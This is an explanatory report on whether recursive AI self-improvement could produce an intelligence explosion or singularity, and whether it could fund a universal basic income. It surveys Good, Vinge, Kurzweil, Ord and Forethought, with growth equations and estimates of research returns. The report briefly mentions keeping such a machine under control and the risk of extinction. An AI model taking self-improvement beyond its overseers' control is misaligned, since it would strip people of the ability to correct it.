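# Could AI that improves itself bring a singularity, solve social problems and make a universal basic income possible?

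## The claim and what its terms mean

Recursive self-improvement means that artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which in turn helps make still better AI. Some technologists expect this feedback to bring on a "singularity", loosely a change so fast that no one can predict what comes after it. They hope that machines would then do every kind of research and overcome disease and poverty. They also hope that the wealth from machine work would let governments provide a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement.

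The argument has four links:

1. AI speeds up its own improvement. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, and sooner.
2. The speed-up spreads. The improved systems take on research in other fields, and then much of the work in the wider economy, so that output grows faster.
3. Faster research solves scientific and social problems, such as disease and poverty.
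4. Machine output makes an income without work both affordable and right.

The last link combines the claim that a country could afford to pay everyone with the claim that it would be just to do so. Either claim could be true without the other. Each link also has weak and strong versions, and people often use the same word for several versions.

### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the version of the argument that later writers quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that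 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good had already taken the idea much further three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more, a baby Newton. The makers would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, and medicine would make giant strides every month. Good also expected overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment because the machines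 would design such efficient robots. The machines would need to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. His guess for the date was 1978.

The next piece in the same book, a short note by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, proposes something close to the fourth link. Selfridge wrote that being unemployed is a harder job than most and that society should reward it accordingly. He added that if the pay were high enough, people would gladly give up half of it to have a job.

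Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name for the event. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the word to the creation of minds more intelligent than ours. Vinge thought these minds might come from computers, large networks, very close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Before then, he expected true technological unemployment, with an ever smaller elite doing the really productive work. He did not promise abundance afterwards. He considered human extinction a possible outcome and doubted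 that it was the most frightening one.

The hopeful version owes most to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), starts from a trend, whereas Good started from a machine. It argues that progress speeds up because technology supplies the tools for making the next technology. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century achieved what would take about twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would achieve about 20,000 years' worth. He predicted that people would merge with their machines, live as long as they wished and overcome "age-old human problems", but added that the same powers would serve our destructive inclinations. *Ray Kurzweil* (Axios, 2018) reports that he expected basic income to be common in the developed world by the early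 2030s and worldwide by the end of that decade. Asked how governments would pay for it, he predicted that massive deflation would make goods much cheaper.

### Three senses of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". The three that matter here are an event beyond prediction, very fast change, and a mathematical infinity.

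The first is Vinge's. He defines the singularity as the point where our models of the world stop working because something smarter than us is driving events. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the reasoning with chess. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play as well as it did. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist.

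Kurzweil's singularity is a period of change so rapid that it looks like a break in history to people living through it, although growth rates stay finite. Economists have put numbers on this sense, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several of them. William Nordhaus set the threshold at economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Tom Davidson used "explosive growth" for more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, and Robin Hanson imagined a world economy that doubles in between a week and a month, compared with about fifteen years now. People also use the term more generally for growth whose rate keeps rising. Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that the strong forms of Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas contradict each other, because extending a smooth curve to the year 2099 means predicting a future that Vinge thought unpredictable.

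In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity passes every finite limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how one can arise from feedback. Let A be some measure of AI capability, and let its rate of growth depend on its present level:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here k is a constant and p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. If p is greater than 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. For example, if p is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and A grows without limit as the time approaches two years.

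Growth can also accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. Ord's example is a growth rate proportional to A × log A. The time each doubling takes then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Researchers who use equations that reach infinity generally think the equations may fit well for a while, until some physical or practical limit takes over. Sandberg complained that some critics dismiss the subject as unphysical because they take "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

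### The terms for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary with them. In a July 2026 news item, the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association that promotes research and debate on basic income, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across all tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

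AI might automate AI research without being general in this sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at making AI programs more efficient, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. It defines research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. By this definition, firms might keep employing human researchers for some time after research becomes automatable.

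"Compute" is computing power, and AI companies use it in three main ways. Training compute is used to make a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run a finished model, including when the model works as a researcher. Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. By this measure, they estimate a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 for matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Because such progress needs no new chips, much of the debate about self-improvement is about software.

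"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is the most contested of these terms. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, holds to an old and narrow sense, in which a single AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Yudkowsky had that in mind in 2008. Few people now insist on it. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sorted current usage by how strong the feedback has to be:

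| What counts as RSI | Who uses the term this way |
|---|---|
| Any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models | Andrej Karpathy (AI researcher), Dwarkesh Patel (podcaster), Elon Musk |
| Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Nathan Lambert (AI researcher) |
| Fully autonomous improvement | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic, an AI company) |

Clark has also used the term both ways, in a "maximalist" version where an AI designs its own successor and a "prosaic" one where AI companies see their productivity compound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) calls the stronger possibility autonomous RSI, though people may still supply the infrastructure and resources. METR's researchers gave up on RSI as a technical term. They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even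 if the number of human researchers and the stock of compute stopped growing. Ord uses RSI for every case, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. This report uses Ord's broad sense from here on.

An "intelligence explosion" is one possible result of RSI, a sharp, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. The looser sense is more common. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes the types by what has to improve. A software explosion needs only better programs. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve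 the chip factories as well. New factories take much longer to build than new models take to train, so the three would run at very different speeds.

### What counts as a basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network defines a basic income by five features. It is periodic, paid at regular intervals and not as a single grant. It is paid in cash, so recipients decide what to buy. It goes to individuals, not households. It is universal, with no means test, and unconditional, with no requirement to work or look for work.

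Several schemes discussed alongside UBI lack one or more of these. A right to a share of computing power, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called "universal basic compute", is not cash. Income support for people who have lost their jobs is not universal. Musk's "universal high income" differs from UBI in size, since "basic" means only a floor. A public fund that owns shares in AI companies could pay a true basic income if it sent everyone an equal dividend at regular intervals.

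### Who holds the whole chain

Altman set out all four links in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman predicted that smart machines would help make smarter ones, that software that can think and learn would do more and more of people's work, and that power would shift further from labour to capital. Most people would end up worse off unless policy changed, so Altman wanted to tax companies and land and share out the proceeds. The title refers to the rule of thumb that computer chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. In a passage reproduced on the blog ashurstock, Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing also halving every two years for decades.

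Altman's later essays describe the middle of the chain. In *Three Observations* (2025) he pictured a million AI agents, each like a fairly junior colleague, working in every field of knowledge work. In another 2025 essay, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), he claimed that faster science will bring enormous gains in the quality of life. His view of the last link, a basic income, has changed. At an event in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, that AI could upset it, and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do. By May, BIEN reports, he no longer believed that fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and he preferred to give citizens a stake in AI itself.

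Musk makes the strongest prediction about the outcome. He expects AI and robotics to make work optional within ten to twenty years, and he says there will be no poverty and so no need to save. Kurzweil also accepts every step of the claim, but BIEN reports that he calls basic income a good idea while expecting people to go on finding work, so his support for it does not depend on jobs disappearing.

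Others accept only some of the links. Vinge accepted runaway progress and mass unemployment, but not that they would end well. Ord takes an intelligence explosion seriously enough to analyse its mathematics, and thinks the danger might justify laws or company rules that restrict self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale, long-term income support for a significant fraction of workers will probably be necessary, and that UBI is one way to provide it. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich sees many ways to share the gains from AI, but asks where the political will would come from.

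In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts the first link. He accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially. He was replying partly to Patel, who had predicted AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

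## How AI could speed up its own improvement

For AI to speed up its own improvement, each gain has to make the next one come sooner. Most accounts of how this could happen require only better software, meaning a model's design, training methods, data and code. In these accounts, an AI company uses copies of its best model as researchers. They find ways to do the same work with less computing, so the company can run more copies on the chips it already has, and the larger group looks for the next gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this route because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

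The staff of AI researchers could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies now employ.

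The estimate assumes that AI matches top human researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. The first such systems may cost far more, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. If AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would bring the cost down.

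Machines have long helped to build better machines. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) discusses the software engineer and futurist Ramez Naam's argument that AI designing AI is less radical than it sounds, since engineers already use their latest technology to make the next. Chan and colleagues accept the precedent, citing better chips that run better chip-design tools. AI may differ in the share of the work it does. A faster design program speeds up only part of an engineer's work, and the rest still moves at the engineer's pace. If AI does the whole job, every improvement in its software effectively enlarges the entire workforce.

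A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers. Two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, and slows down if it more than doubles.

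### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation have an equation for this race. Write S for the efficiency of AI software and L for the research labour working on it:

dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

The constant a only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much effort researchers lose by working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, a × L^λ / S^β, so the better the software already is, the more labour it takes to improve it by another 10 per cent.

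With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. With full automation it grows with the software, because each researcher is a program running on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. So L = kS for some constant k, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = c × S^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now c × S^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. The ratio is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, but the research staff has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

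Here r always means the ratio. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which the first section called p. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the dividing line, but elsewhere they differ unless β is exactly 1.

Take software whose efficiency is tripling every year at the moment when AI takes over all the research, and give λ the value 1:

| | Ideas get harder slowly | Ideas get harder fast |
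|---|---|---|
| β | 2/3 | 1.25 |
| r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 79% | 119% |
| Change in pace | Ten times as fast after about 2.5 years | Half as fast after about 3.6 years |
| Efficiency by then, compared with the start | 1,000 times | 16 times |

At r = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven or eight months. The growth rate rises with the cube root of S, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes it ten times as high. At that rate, a doubling takes about 23 days, and the equation reaches infinity some three months later. At r = 0.8, progress slows, but efficiency still rises 16-fold in 3.6 years, compared with about 55-fold at a steady pace. Forethought makes a similar point with r at 0.7. If the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. Forethought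 roughly compares this to the recent yearly gain in the best AI from all sources, including more and better chips.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ strongly affects how quickly. If r stays at 1.5 but λ falls to 0.5, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and the pace takes about five years to increase tenfold.

Ord adds that this equation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the number of researchers grows without them becoming cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and would presumably increase both its numbers and its intelligence.

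### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so every estimate of r comes from the record of human research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers has also grown, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of researchers. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28 per cent a year for problems with large datasets. American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the two gives an r of about 4, an estimate Forethought calls especially shaky.

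Most of their other figures come from the research group Epoch, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a program needs to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
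| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight of these, with an estimate of 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). They raise this to between 1 and 4 because Epoch's method leaves out gains made after a model's main training run and does not fully capture new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips would lack two advantages that past researchers had. Those researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year, and each new scale of hardware gave them a fresh set of easy discoveries.

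Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes a fizzle. (Eth and Davidson are also among the co-authors of Chan's paper, so it is not an independent check on their conclusion.)

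Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how soon progress would be ten times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, and a year's progress at today's speed takes about five weeks.

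The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while λ is usually included to account for researchers getting in each other's way. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about three years if it were 0.6, a value Forethought has used elsewhere. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

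Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Their derivation is cleanest when S measures how efficiently a finished model runs, because that determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. The available estimates instead use training efficiency, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better-trained model is worth. The estimates are too low if one genius can do what no number of mediocre researchers can, and too high if past software gains depended on growing compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. Counting paper authors is also a crude way to measure research effort, and could make the estimates too high or too low. Finally, economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent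 a year, and an intelligence explosion would go far outside that range.

### How big and how fast

Even with r above 1, acceleration must eventually end, because software can only get so much out of a given computer. No program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how much software can still improve. A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to estimate this.

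Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant. Research input combines labour and compute for experiments, weighted equally, so a shortage of experiments slows progress without stopping it. That is a strong assumption, and the case for weaker or stronger limits from computing power is a debate of its own. The simulation then draws four quantities at random, many times over:

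- The jump in the pace of software progress when the AI researchers first start work lies between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The room left for improvement is 6 to 16 powers of ten, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.
- Doubling the number of parallel researchers raises the pace by between 11 and 52 per cent, with a median of 23 per cent.

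More than three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and more than ten years did in about 20 per cent. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a new paradigm.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8, arguing that better training yields more capable AI researchers as well as more of them, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by the time AI can do all the research. Some of these corrections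 are large and rest on thin evidence, and the result is just above the threshold of 1.

The median case therefore involves little runaway feedback. With r at 1.2 and the median loss from parallel work, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Because r falls as software nears its limits, progress starts to slow after software has improved by a few powers of ten. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so if software improves eight times as fast, AI makes about four years of overall progress in a year even without any feedback.

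The authors admit "massive uncertainties" in all their parameters, and they worry most about their estimate of the room for improvement. They equate a human lifetime of learning to about 10^24 calculations and assume that developers will use 10^28 to train the first AI able to do all AI research. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before machines learn as efficiently as people. They then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People study relevant material for only part of the day, for example, and don't live long enough to learn as much as their brains could hold.

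### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam, who had earlier argued that machines improving machines was nothing very new, calculates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology. He also says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

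*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, gives his reasons for doubting that one will happen. AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, and each increase in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign yet of an acceleration. Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model of self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

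Naam's gap is much wider than the estimates of r suggest, since even the lowest value in Davidson and Houlden's range, 0.4, would need to rise only two and a half times to reach 1. The two sides may disagree because they count different things as progress. Estimates of r based on efficiency count doublings of efficiency, and each doubling might add little to what a model can work out. In a follow-up post, Naam sees diminishing returns at every step of improving AI and thinks they would remain even if autonomous AI did all the research and coding.

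The follow-up, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is mainly about running many copies at once, which bears on λ. In the experiments he collects, more agents solve many problems faster, but they help much less with problems that a single agent finds too hard. Those gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. At 100 agents, they are already far below what studies predicting an intelligence explosion assume. If that holds, 20 million copies would be much less useful than they sound.

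However, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had worked badly. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending each other messages, so experiments on models without that training may understate what teams of agents can do. The article claims only that splitting up a task gets substantially more done in a given time, "at least up to a point".

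The argument that AI has not yet accelerated progress is weaker than it was. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Sceptics answered, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster. The dispute is about today's partial automation, and a doubled rate is compatible with r above or below 1. Smith cites another reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became superb, because both have plenty of easy results left for anyone persistent enough to find them. This might be true for a while, but β measures how quickly the easy results run out.

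In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers the kind of growth this requires scientifically implausible because good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, one slow component can hold up a whole process, and physical limits constrain hardware. He also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in chess ratings. Thorstad therefore thinks the claim needs very good evidence, and he concludes that its best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't supply it.

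The equation already includes some of these objections. Chan and colleagues agree that in fields from computer hardware to drug development, the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and β represents this effect. It would rule out accelerating progress if the number of researchers were fixed. But an automated workforce grows with its own results, so the question is whether it grows faster than the number of researchers needed. Physical limits matter only if they are close, and Forethought sees no good reason to expect them just above human ability, since humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

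The chess example is weakened by its dependence on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. Returns to computing power that look poor in Elo can therefore look much better on the basic measure, where linear progress in Elo becomes exponential. Because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, the same problem weakens the argument that growth will accelerate, since a growth rate that rises on one scale can be constant on another.

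Thorstad's demand for strong evidence holds up better against these replies than his specific objections do. The estimates of r come mostly from narrow fields, are close to 1 once corrected for fixed hardware, and are based on a human workforce that grew along with its computers. They make acceleration a serious possibility but are far too weak to establish it.

### What a true singularity would need

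The equation for S treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up further progress. In practice, improvement comes in rounds: a company trains a model, the model finds improvements, and the company uses them to train the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve describes well enough. A round of AI improvement may last months or years, which is too long for the steps to be ignored.

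If every round of improvement takes the same time, capability never becomes infinite, however strong the feedback. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each round adds A². A then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million, which is far faster than exponential growth. But only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date. If A instead grows continuously, following dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity in the time one round takes.

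Ord proves exactly when growth in rounds does produce a singularity. Two conditions have to hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together, grow without limit.

A singularity requires both that the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and that their gains add up without limit. If the rounds shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, and A reaches infinity in that time even if the nth round's gain is only 1/n.

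Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple case of this in 1985, in which AI supplies all the labour needed to keep doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … adds up to 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the time per doubling shrinks fast enough and speed doubles every time.

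If no round can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and speed then doubles every month. Speed would no longer become infinite in a finite time, but computers would still become about 4,000 times faster in the year after those five rounds. Removing the singularity therefore does little to make such a process manageable.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and applying better methods to a model's main training run takes months. Redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds, but these quick rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they soon stop producing gains. Forethought argues that companies could keep shortening their training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient,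 a company could make each run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Ord expects this shortening to reach a limit too.

Generation time also complicates the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate. The last of their nine doublings takes about two weeks, but they note that a large training run can now take three months or more. Either one run would have to yield several doublings, or most of the gains would have to come without a new run, for instance from further training of an existing model. They mention the second possibility and say that nobody knows how much improvement it can produce.

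In Ord's analysis, strong feedback by default makes growth faster than exponential but never infinite. In one plausible course he sketches, progress is exponential while people do all the research. As AI takes over, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again at machine speed, and it finally levels off as improvements run out.

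While such a process was under way, it would be hard to tell where it was heading. Ord imagines some measure of AI growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite for ever, even though it looks like the approach to a singularity. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on what happens at every later level, so measuring r over a few years cannot settle the question. Even a measure that did reach infinity might mean little. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures would become infinite, which would mean only that it was right 100 per cent of the time.

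Self-improvement could still be fast. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster and feedback added nothing more, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

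## Computing power, data and tasks that resist automation

AI researchers learn mostly by experiment, and experiments take computing power. To find out whether a new training method works, for example, someone has to train one model with it and another without it. The equation for a self-improving workforce leaves out this limit by assuming that more researchers always bring faster progress. A company that automated its research overnight would have millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, so most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

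How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers can save compute by designing better tests, running them on smaller models and stopping unpromising tests early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it will keep the ratio the same, like a bus company that needs one driver for each bus.

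### What the elasticity does to research output

The standard formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let K be the compute for experiments, L the amount of thinking and Y the resulting research output. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If K and L both equal 1 today, Y also equals 1. When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 2KL/(K + L). If K stays at 1, a hundredfold increase in thinking (L) raises Y to 200/101, or about 1.98, and Y approaches 2 as L grows without limit. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L). The same increase in L then raises Y to 10, and Y has no upper limit.

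| σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | With a million times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

With a fixed stock of chips, any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output. Once research reached that ceiling, progress would slow down because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Software progress could accelerate forever only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. In that case an unchanging human staff could set off an explosion without any AI, which is hard to believe. At σ = 1 an explosion is possible, but with equal weights the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 2 instead of 1, and the central estimates for subfields of AI are only 1.2 to 1.9. The simple condition from the previous section holds only when σ is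 above 1.

### Four companies, two opposite answers

These conditions come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also tried to measure σ for AI research, using 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and compute per employee rose so much in response that they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, thinking and compute can easily replace each other.

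Then they accounted for the growth in model size. If researchers must test ideas on something close in size to the largest current models, the relevant measure is the number of such tests a company can afford. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one test rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without it. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and thinking near-perfect complements.

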